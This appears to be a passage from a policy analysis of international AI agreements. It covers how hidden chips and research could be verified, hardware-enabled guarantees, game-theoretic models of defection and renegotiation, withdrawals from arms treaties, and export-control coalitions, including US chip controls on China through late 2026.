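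Sales records narrow the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Electricity use might not expose a large hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that can supply that much, so a state might be able to generate the power in secret.

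A smaller secret programme is harder to find but also slower. In the earlier example, where the gap is 100, suppose that the follower uses only 1% of its research chips. Under Gan's square-root rule, its own research would run at a tenth of the normal speed. If it still learned from the leader as fast as before, it would catch up in about 28 months instead of 12, leaving aside growth in computing power. Inspectors would therefore have more than twice as long to find the programme.

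Better algorithms would reduce this advantage by lowering the number of chips a violation requires. If that number halved every year, for example, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, close to the size at which satellites begin to miss such projects. A long pause might therefore have to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips.

Research is much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, too little for any known method to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them properly takes enough chips to be easier to detect. It also helps that few people have the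 right skills, probably tens of thousands, although this will matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

Most of Scher's 28 possible mechanisms therefore involve people and company processes:

- Whistleblowers could receive rewards and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Resident auditors could work inside AI companies, much as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic are meant to. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
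- An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, so that human inspectors never see the trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that it saw all the code and that nobody had tampered with it.
- Inspectors could have the right to search any site at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have this right but have never used it, which suggests that governments may be reluctant to act on a suspicion even when the rules allow it.

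### Chips that can prove what they have done

A proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a tamper-resistant security processor beside each AI chip to provide verifiable evidence of how the owner had used the chip. The processor could show, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. Because the owner could prove this without handing over the model or its data, the technology could make Coe and Vaynman's trade-off less severe.

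Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also examine how it would change the incentive to defect first. In their model, cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0. Once one side defects, the other follows. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, and the first to defect wins with probability *F*, neither side has a reason to defect when

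*W*(1 − *q*)*F* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *q* at 10%, the agreement is stable if *F*, the cheater's chance of winning, is below 0.74. For evenly matched rivals, *F* would be 0.5 if the other side noticed the violation at once, and a longer delay brings it closer to 1. So the hardware needs to reveal a violation before the head start raises *F* from 0.5 to 0.74. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to about 0.56, and almost any head start would break the agreement.

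The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it assigns losing to a rival the same value as a catastrophe, 0. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

The guarantees could also enforce rules directly. Chips might block forbidden training jobs, and changing the rules might require signatures from all the major states, so no government could simply withdraw. But a state that found a way to unlock its own chips would gain a head start while its rivals unlocked theirs, so Aarne and Petrie generally prefer verification alone, even though it would leave both sides with many unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. They think built-in rules would be more stable if a violation lasting a few hours could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025.

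Each side would also have to trust hardware that the other might have helped to make. One remedy is to give every device two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Another is to test finished devices at random. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Neither remedy helps with the millions of chips already in use without such processors. Inspectors would have to track those by other means, and a state could hide some and report them lost.

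## Preparing for withdrawal and for shifts in power

An agreement that suits both parties when they sign it can stop suiting one of them later, even if nobody cheats. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader and a follower split 100 into 60 and 40, because without a deal they would have got 45 and 25. Suppose they make this split every year, and the follower's technology improves until it could get 42 a year alone. It will then leave unless the leader offers it more than 40. The agreement still gives them 13 more in total than they would get separately, so under Nash's solution the leader would now get 51.5 and the follower 48.5.

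### Why a leader may refuse to sign

A leader that foresaw this change would still sign if it expected never to get more than 45 alone. It might refuse if racing now could secure something it would lose by waiting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational states fight even though some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. States hide how strong they are, and they sometimes can't commit themselves to the settlement.

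Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this commitment problem depends on how large and fast the shift in power is. If the shift is large and fast enough, the party that gains strength is certain to want to break its earlier promises, so its rival acts first.

Suppose the leader could secure 450 over the whole future by racing now. If it signs instead, the follower can give it at most the full 100 available in the first year. After that, a stronger follower will concede only as much as the leader could still secure by racing. If a year's delay reduces that amount to 400, signing could be worth up to 500, so a deal is possible. If the delay reduces it to 300, signing is worth at most 400, and the leader will refuse any terms. If the fall from 450 to 300 took three years, a deal would still be possible, because the leader would lose only 50 each year and the follower could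 make up that loss.

Powell finds the same mechanism when parties bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Chips also have this property, because a follower that accepts them in exchange for holding back could later use them to demand better terms.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it. That conclusion depends on leaders foreseeing the shift in power and expecting it to be decisive. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that shifts this large usually come from a state's decision to build a particular weapon, so a rival that can observe the programme may be able to deter it. If they are right, monitoring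 can help states deal with shifts in power as well as with cheating.

### Exit clauses, escape clauses and fixed terms

An exit clause makes joining an agreement less risky by letting a party leave legally, usually after a notice period. Suppose a ten-year agreement has a 70% chance of bringing a state a total gain of 5 and a 30% chance of bringing it a loss of 2 a year. A state that could never leave would expect a loss of 2.5, so it would not sign. If it could give one year's notice as soon as the agreement turned out badly, it would expect a gain of 2.9. It would sign with any notice period up to almost six years.

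The same clause also makes leaving easier for a state that benefits from the agreement but would benefit more as a free rider. Rising and declining powers are therefore likely to disagree about it. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make exit difficult. If the leader in AI and a follower both expected the follower to overtake, the follower would want exit to be easy and the leader would want it to be hard.

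An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations for a while without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model governments that sometimes face unexpected political pressure to raise trade barriers. In their model, agreements last longer and are easier to reach if a government can deviate temporarily by accepting a penalty that the parties set in advance.

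The penalty for using an escape clause must be neither too low nor too high. Suppose that suspending a limit for a year usually gains a state 3 units but would gain it 20 in an occasional bad year, and that the state would lose 15 if the agreement ended. Without an escape clause, the state breaks the agreement in the first bad year. If the penalty is below 3, the state is tempted to use the clause every year, and if it is above 15, the state would rather lose the agreement. With a penalty between 3 and 15, the state uses the clause only in bad years and the agreement survives.

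Escape clauses, which let a party temporarily suspend its commitments, suit AI agreements less well than trade agreements. A government that raises a tariff in a bad year can lower it again later, but a company that trains a more capable model during a suspension still has the model afterwards. The conditions for using the clause would have to remove that advantage, for example by requiring the company to lock the model away or by letting the other parties do the same amount of training.

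The parties can also agree to a fixed term and plan to renegotiate at the end. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, and they learn more from experience. They have more reason to plan for renegotiation when this uncertainty is greater. Koremenos's later *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested a related prediction on a random sample of treaties and found that states choose limited terms more often when uncertainty is high.

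The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how a limited term can help parties reach agreement when their relative strength is changing. Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that preserved their dominance, while African producers with fast-growing output wanted room to expand. They settled on a limited term with provisions for renegotiation, so neither group had to accept the other's terms permanently.

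Scheduled renegotiation encourages each side to spend money beforehand on strengthening its position, so that it gets a larger share next time. Under Nash's bargaining solution, a party that raises its outside option (what it would get without a deal) by 10 gets 5 more a year, so it would pay almost 5 a year to do so. A country might start an AI project only to strengthen its hand in the talks. If both countries did this equally, their shares would stay the same and they would have wasted the money.

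There is also some evidence against flexibility in general. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements?* finds that ceasefires with more flexible provisions are more likely to be violated. The paper argues that flexibility relies on the parties continuing to deal with each other, and can make a commitment problem worse if they won't. This is a concern for AI agreements, because a party with a decisive lead could stop needing to deal with the others. But negotiators may write more flexibility into the ceasefires they trust least, which would produce the same pattern even if flexibility did no harm.

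What parties learn from experience can lead them to end an agreement as well as improve it. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, study agreements that favour one party, though nobody knows at the start which one. Each party joins if it is optimistic enough and leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Vague terms slow this learning and so prolong the agreement. An AI agreement could make little use of vague terms, since inspectors need precise limits to check.

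### How five arms agreements ended

The table compares five endings. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the INF Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| Agreement and who left | Stated reason | Notice | What followed |
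| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea, 2003 | American hostility and unfair treatment by inspectors | One day, although the treaty requires three months | First nuclear test in 2006, then UN sanctions |
| ABM Treaty: United States, 2002 | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states | Six months | American interceptors in Alaska from 2004 |
| INF Treaty: United States, 2019 | Russia's violation | Six months | American test of a previously banned type of missile 16 days later |
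| New START: expired in February 2026 | For not replacing it: China's build-up and Russian weapons outside the treaty | None needed | No negotiations on new limits by December 2026 |
| Landmine treaty: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, 2025–26 | Threat from Russia, which never joined | Six months | Plans for new mine production in three of the five |

North Korea was cheating on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty long before it left. In 1992 international inspectors found that its declared plutonium did not match their measurements, and it refused to let them visit two suspect sites. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, and the notice period left diplomats time to act. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and the following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme.

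In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it counted the days of notice that had already passed in 1993 and claimed that it needed only one more. A treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that suspends its notice to begin the full notice period again if it later decides to withdraw.

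Russia's violation of the INF Treaty also went on for years before the treaty ended. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States waited more than four years to give notice of withdrawal. In early 2026, images of debris from Russian strikes confirmed that Russia had used the missile in Ukraine. In both cases, the early signs of cheating were evidence that did not fit a state's declarations, and then the state's denial or refusal to let inspectors check.

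Before a state withdraws openly, it tends to complain about what the treaty prevents it from doing, or about countries outside it, and to start planning or paying for what the treaty forbids. George W. Bush campaigned for president on building a missile defence that the ABM Treaty prohibited, more than a year before he gave notice of withdrawal. Russia's first response was mild. It abandoned START II, a nuclear treaty that had never come into force, but had already signed another that cut deployed warheads. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal, so the full response came long after the notice period ended.

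The landmine withdrawals were also easy to foresee. Ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, and the first formal notices followed in June. Poland explained that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the remaining members expressed regret, and that more countries have left this treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty.

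None of the five countries changed its mind during the notice period, but the delay gave them time to prepare. In December, two months before Poland's exit took effect, a Polish deputy minister said the country would resume making mines (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). By the time the exit took effect, the prime minister was promising that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within two days.

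Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty delays any withdrawal by a country at war until the war ends. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the lawyer Robert Kolb agrees that Ukraine cannot suspend it with immediate effect, but wonders whether such strict rules will discourage states from joining similar treaties. These rules hold members in the treaty when they most want to leave, and cautious states will consider that before they sign.

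An agreement can end because its term runs out, even if no party cheats or decides to leave. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and could be extended only once, for five years. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, though it said it would keep to the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits after that, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

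In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not formally responded by the time the treaty ended. American officials wanted a treaty that covered China and all of Russia's nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a treaty between two powers was obsolete because China's arsenal had grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. China says that Russia and the United States should make cuts first.

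The early signs that New START would expire were an unanswered offer, the end of data exchange, and demands to include a third country that did not want to join. The deadline also made expiry more likely, because both governments had to act to keep the treaty's limits, and the limits lapsed when one did nothing. If an agreement renews itself unless a party gives notice, as the Washington Naval Treaty did, a government that wants to end it must at least announce that.

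So far, the end of New START has not clearly led to an arms race. Liang reports that Russia's foreign minister said a week later that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. But Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement included no steps towards limits.

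The lack of a nuclear arms treaty is less dangerous because each side can respond to the other's buildup. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months, and refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. The United States and Russia could both nearly double their deployed arsenals, but neither would be likely to become able to disarm the other before it could react. A country that fell behind in AI might not have that much time to respond.

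### Review dates and notice periods for AI

The arms treaties in the table required three to six months' notice of withdrawal, and the weapons they covered usually take years to develop. A country's whole lead in AI could be six months, so the United States and China might have to revise an agreement several times between one review of a nuclear treaty and the next.

How often the parties need to renegotiate depends on how fast their outside options change. In the example at the start of this section, the 60–40 split fails once the follower's outside option rises from 25 to above 40. If it rises by 1 a month, the parties have 15 months to agree on new terms. If it rises by 2.5 a month, they have six months, and if renegotiation takes four, they would have to begin after two. Renegotiation can take much longer than that, and the United States and Russia failed to negotiate a successor to New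 START in five years.

A formula that adjusts the terms automatically would avoid some of this. Under Nash's solution, the follower's share would rise by half as much as its outside option. The agreement would hold until that option had risen by 30, to 55, when the two outside options would add up to 100 and there would be nothing left to gain from agreeing. The agreement would therefore last twice as long as one with a fixed split.

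The leader could also give the follower more than it needs at first. A fixed split of 55 for the leader and 45 for the follower would still hold when the follower's option reached 42. Over two equally long periods, one before the rise and one after, the leader would get 110 in total, compared with 111.5 if it started at 60 and renegotiated to 51.5. That small loss may be worth accepting to avoid talks that could fail. But the parties would have to predict the rise fairly well, since a share of 45 would not hold if the follower's option reached 50.

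Nobody can directly observe how well a party would do without the agreement, so a formula for setting the terms would have to use something inspectors can count, such as working AI chips. That would give the parties a reason to accumulate chips just to improve their terms. A chip count could also miss a breakthrough in algorithms. The agreement might therefore need frequent checks of the figures, perhaps every three months, and a right to call an early review after a major advance. Freezing the number of chips would slow the shift in power, which would allow more time between reviews.

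A notice period should be long enough for the slowest party to prepare for the end of the agreement. If one country needs two months to restart its training programme, a one-month notice period would leave it exposed for the second month. Inspections should continue throughout the notice period. A party can spend that time getting ready, as Poland did, and in AI it could assemble chips and data so that a large training run starts on the first permitted day. The other parties need to be free to make the same preparations.

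The same notice period should not apply to a party responding to a violation. In Gan's model of a pause, the time a follower needs to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. If the leader discovers the violation after three months and takes two months to restart, it responds within five months, which is soon enough even two years into the pause. If it also had to give six months' notice, it would need 11 months, and the follower could catch up in less time than that well before the end of the first year.

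An agreement could therefore require several months' notice for an ordinary withdrawal but allow an immediate, limited response to a violation. A party that wanted to leave early would then have a reason to accuse its rival falsely. The agreement could reduce that temptation by having a joint technical body rule on the evidence within days, and by letting the injured party do only as much extra training as the violator had done. But a quick ruling is more likely to be wrong, and the injured party might lose its chance to respond while waiting for a certain one.

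The parties also need to agree on what happens if a third developer catches up. Concern about a country outside the agreement contributed to the end of New START and drove the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, and some AI companies' pledges already stop binding them if a rival races ahead. The United States and China could agree in advance to hold a review if an outsider's progress passed a set level, and to raise both countries' limits temporarily by a fixed amount if the outsider refused to join. The increase would give each country less reason to leave and race without limits, but it would still speed up development, and the outsider might speed up in response.

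## Holding a group of technology suppliers together

Governments whose companies make an advanced technology sometimes agree to block its sale to a rival. This arrangement, called an export control regime, resembles a cartel, except that its members hold back sales to weaken a customer rather than to raise prices.

Suppose two countries make machines that a rival would spend 10 a year on. If both sell, each earns 5. If both refuse, the rival's armed forces fall behind, which each country values at 7. If only one refuses, the other earns the full 10 and the rival's forces fall behind only slightly, which is worth 1 to each country.

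| What a country does | The other refuses to sell | The other sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to sell | 7 | 1 |
| Sells | 11 | 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by 4 if it sells, whatever the other does. A dominant member can make up that difference by compensating its partners with aid or orders, or by threatening to shut their companies out of its market. A shared enemy also helps, because it makes refusal more valuable. If the payoff to each country when both refuse rose from 7 to more than 11 and nothing else changed, each would refuse as long as it expected the other to.

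The coalition breaks up more easily if the rival can buy a good substitute elsewhere. Refusing together might then be worth only 1 to each member, and both would rather sell. Unequal costs also weaken the coalition. If the rival would spend 8 of its 10 in one country, that country does better when both sell than when both refuse, so it needs compensation just to join. So does a country that takes the threat less seriously and values the rival's delay at 3 instead of 7.

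### CoCom

The United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952, and CoCom eventually had 17 members. It had no founding treaty. Officials met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to request an exception, which any other member could veto. Adding an item to the lists also required unanimous agreement, so the United States could not tighten the rules without its allies' consent.

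In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that CoCom's strength depended on how well the United States led it. The allies cooperated most when the United States limited export controls to goods of clear military value and held its own exporters to the same rules. They resisted when Washington wanted a broader embargo to damage the Soviet economy.

The allies accepted a broad embargo for a time because of the Korean War. The United States also threatened, in the Battle Act of 1951, to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never did so. After the war, the allies wanted more trade, and CoCom shortened its lists in 1954. Three years later, Britain stopped applying the stricter limits on sales to China, and other members followed.

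In the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved, the United States became the largest user of exceptions, which made it harder to ask others to give up sales. The United States took a tougher line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies in fulfilling the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months.

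In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped eight large milling machines to the Soviet Union between 1982 and 1984, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, but the companies got export licences by describing them as simpler models. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale informed CoCom in late 1985. Japan's trade ministry at first accepted the companies' denials, and the affair became public only in 1987, after the United States pressed the Japanese and Norwegian governments.

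The first contract was worth about $17 million. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban the whole Toshiba group's products. After heavy lobbying, Congress passed a milder law in 1988. For three years, it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market and their parent companies from federal contracts. Japan stopped Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five. The chairman and president of Toshiba, the parent company, resigned.

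The penalties made later violations riskier, but they came too late to keep the machines out of Soviet shipyards. The harm from the sale is uncertain because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators reported that companies in other member countries, including France, had made similar sales. The affair shows that a dominant member can punish cheating by restricting access to its market, but cheating may go undetected for years when each government polices its own exporters.

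CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members wanted to trade with Russia and wanted its help in controlling sales to other countries, and they ended CoCom on 31 March 1994.

### An arrangement without a veto

The much looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, replaced CoCom. Its members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology, but each government decides for itself what to export. Members report some of their refusals to one another. A government may still approve a sale that another has refused, although for some goods it has to tell the others afterwards.

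Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, not including China. The arrangement names no common enemy, so former opponents could join. But changing its control lists takes consensus, so Russia can block new controls. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have introduced matching national controls outside Wassenaar on technologies such as quantum computers. Washington also had to look for another way to restrict AI chips.

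### The chip coalition

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted before its partners agreed to join, so American companies bore the first losses. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research each expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023. If their customers could have switched to Dutch and Japanese machines, the controls would have cost American companies a lot and done little to slow China.

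The Netherlands had withheld ASML's most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019. In January 2023 it and Japan agreed with the United States to go further. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in September. Both shared some of Washington's concern about China and had reason to expect that Washington might impose its own rules on their companies if they did not join. In December 2024 the United States extended its equipment controls to many foreign-made machines. It exempted those from countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, which in effect rewarded the two for joining.

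The delay gave Chinese companies time to stock up. In early 2024, China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales. The table shows the main changes in American policy. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls.

| Date | American decision |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
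| November 2023 | Covers chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April–May 2025 | Restricts Nvidia's weaker H20 chip, then announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Lets H20 sales to China resume |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case |
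| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad |

The November 2023 changes also extended the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment to more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists 21 besides China and Macau, all under an American arms embargo.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 restriction of April 2025, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and the government reversed the restriction within months. The H200 rule was a larger concession, because the H200 is much more capable than the H20. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the United States had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. The new rule required sellers to show that American supply was sufficient and to have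 an American laboratory test the chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the rule also limited the total computing power of chips shipped to China to half that of chips shipped to American customers.

By Mastanduno's standard, these reversals weakened American leadership, much as the exceptions of the 1970s had. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales to stop China from making chips that Nvidia might be allowed to sell there.

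### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can also get restricted chips through middlemen. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing in December 2026. Nvidia had just announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips.

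Renting was easier, because a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip crossing China's border. In late May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign offices, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates to 2023. But the requirement depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian firm could still buy them and rent them to Chinese customers.

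A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one.
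- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence wherever the customers are, unless the buyer or its parent company is based in the United States.

The threshold is far below the roughly 10,000 chips at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre, so the United States will have to depend on what operators and exporters disclose about their customers. An operator might also split a large Chinese customer's work among separate sites to stay under the limit, which is presumably why the rule counts linked sites together.

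None of the five countries makes the restricted chips, so the coalition doesn't need them to withhold anything, but they bear much of the cost. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says Chinese companies dominate the rental market for AI computing in Southeast Asia and thinks the low threshold covers almost any AI data centre. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts investment in Malaysian data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, some of it in projects that relied on Chinese customers.

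Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026) reports that, within a week of the rule, Asian operators were trying to rent their chips to American customers instead. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% to $7.19 between the end of October and late November, although rental prices can fall for other reasons. Malaysia has chosen to cooperate, at least on companies that Washington has blacklisted. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) lists Singapore-based Megaspeed among seven companies that operators should not serve. A host country that refused to cooperate could lose access to American chips, which would hurt it more than losing seven customers.

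### Forcing the allies to follow

In early December 2026 Congress was preparing to add three more measures to its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had supported them for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
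- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones, or face American restrictions.

The MATCH Act, a US bill, puts the coalition at risk. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that it would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. According to Faisal, negotiators have since softened this, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, which would be worth roughly €2.3 billion a quarter based on its third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion.

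The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would not be dictated to. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar government protest about the bill's reach. According to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026), parliament wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, while Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from the rest of Europe.

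A threat can work where persuasion has failed. In the example at the start of this section, a supplier that expects to lose more than 4 in the American market will stop selling. ASML also depends on American parts, so the Netherlands would find it hard to ignore the law. But the 1982 pipeline dispute shows that allies may resist together when Washington tries to command their companies. Even if they comply, they might enforce the rules less carefully, or encourage their companies to design American parts out of their machines, which would weaken future American threats.

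### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese AI companies have recently reported delays, though only through unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes two cases. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not finished it, and the November rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

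Neither case shows the effect of the chip controls alone. One source attributed Z.AI's delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). Moonshot's estimate is a forecast about a complete cut-off that has not happened. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure on Chinese developers from both the US government and American AI companies, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes.

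Distillation is a substitute for chips. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that it could undercut the controls, because developers can draw on American models' abilities without paying the full cost of producing them. Z.AI has also economised by releasing a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November. The company says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times its size. It has an interest in saying so, but Chinese developers have remained within months of the American frontier after four years of controls.

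Chinese chipmakers are a slower-growing substitute. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Beijing has tried to create a market for domestic chips, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, even though American rules allow it to apply for licences, and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It is unclear how much American controls caused the shift to Chinese chips, since China wanted its own chip industry before 2022.

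The controls have not stopped Chinese AI from spreading, even in the United States. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap. A study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. A company that downloads a model supplies the computing power itself, so Chinese developers can reach foreign users without having the chips to serve them.

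These facts suggest that the coalition has made Chinese development slower and more expensive without stopping it. The reported delays are encouraging if the goal was to keep China's best models some months further behind. The coalition has been much less successful at keeping capable Chinese models out of use, because a few successful releases are enough to supply everyone who can download them.

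### Whether a coalition against a rival helps an agreement with it

A supplier coalition could make an AI agreement with China easier to reach and to keep. If the coalition slows China's growth in computing power, the United States would have more time to respond to a secret Chinese advance and more room to slow its own AI development first. The tracking that reveals smuggling would also help inspectors check compliance with the agreement.

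Export controls also give the United States something to trade. In November 2025, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that extended restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 and was part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need.

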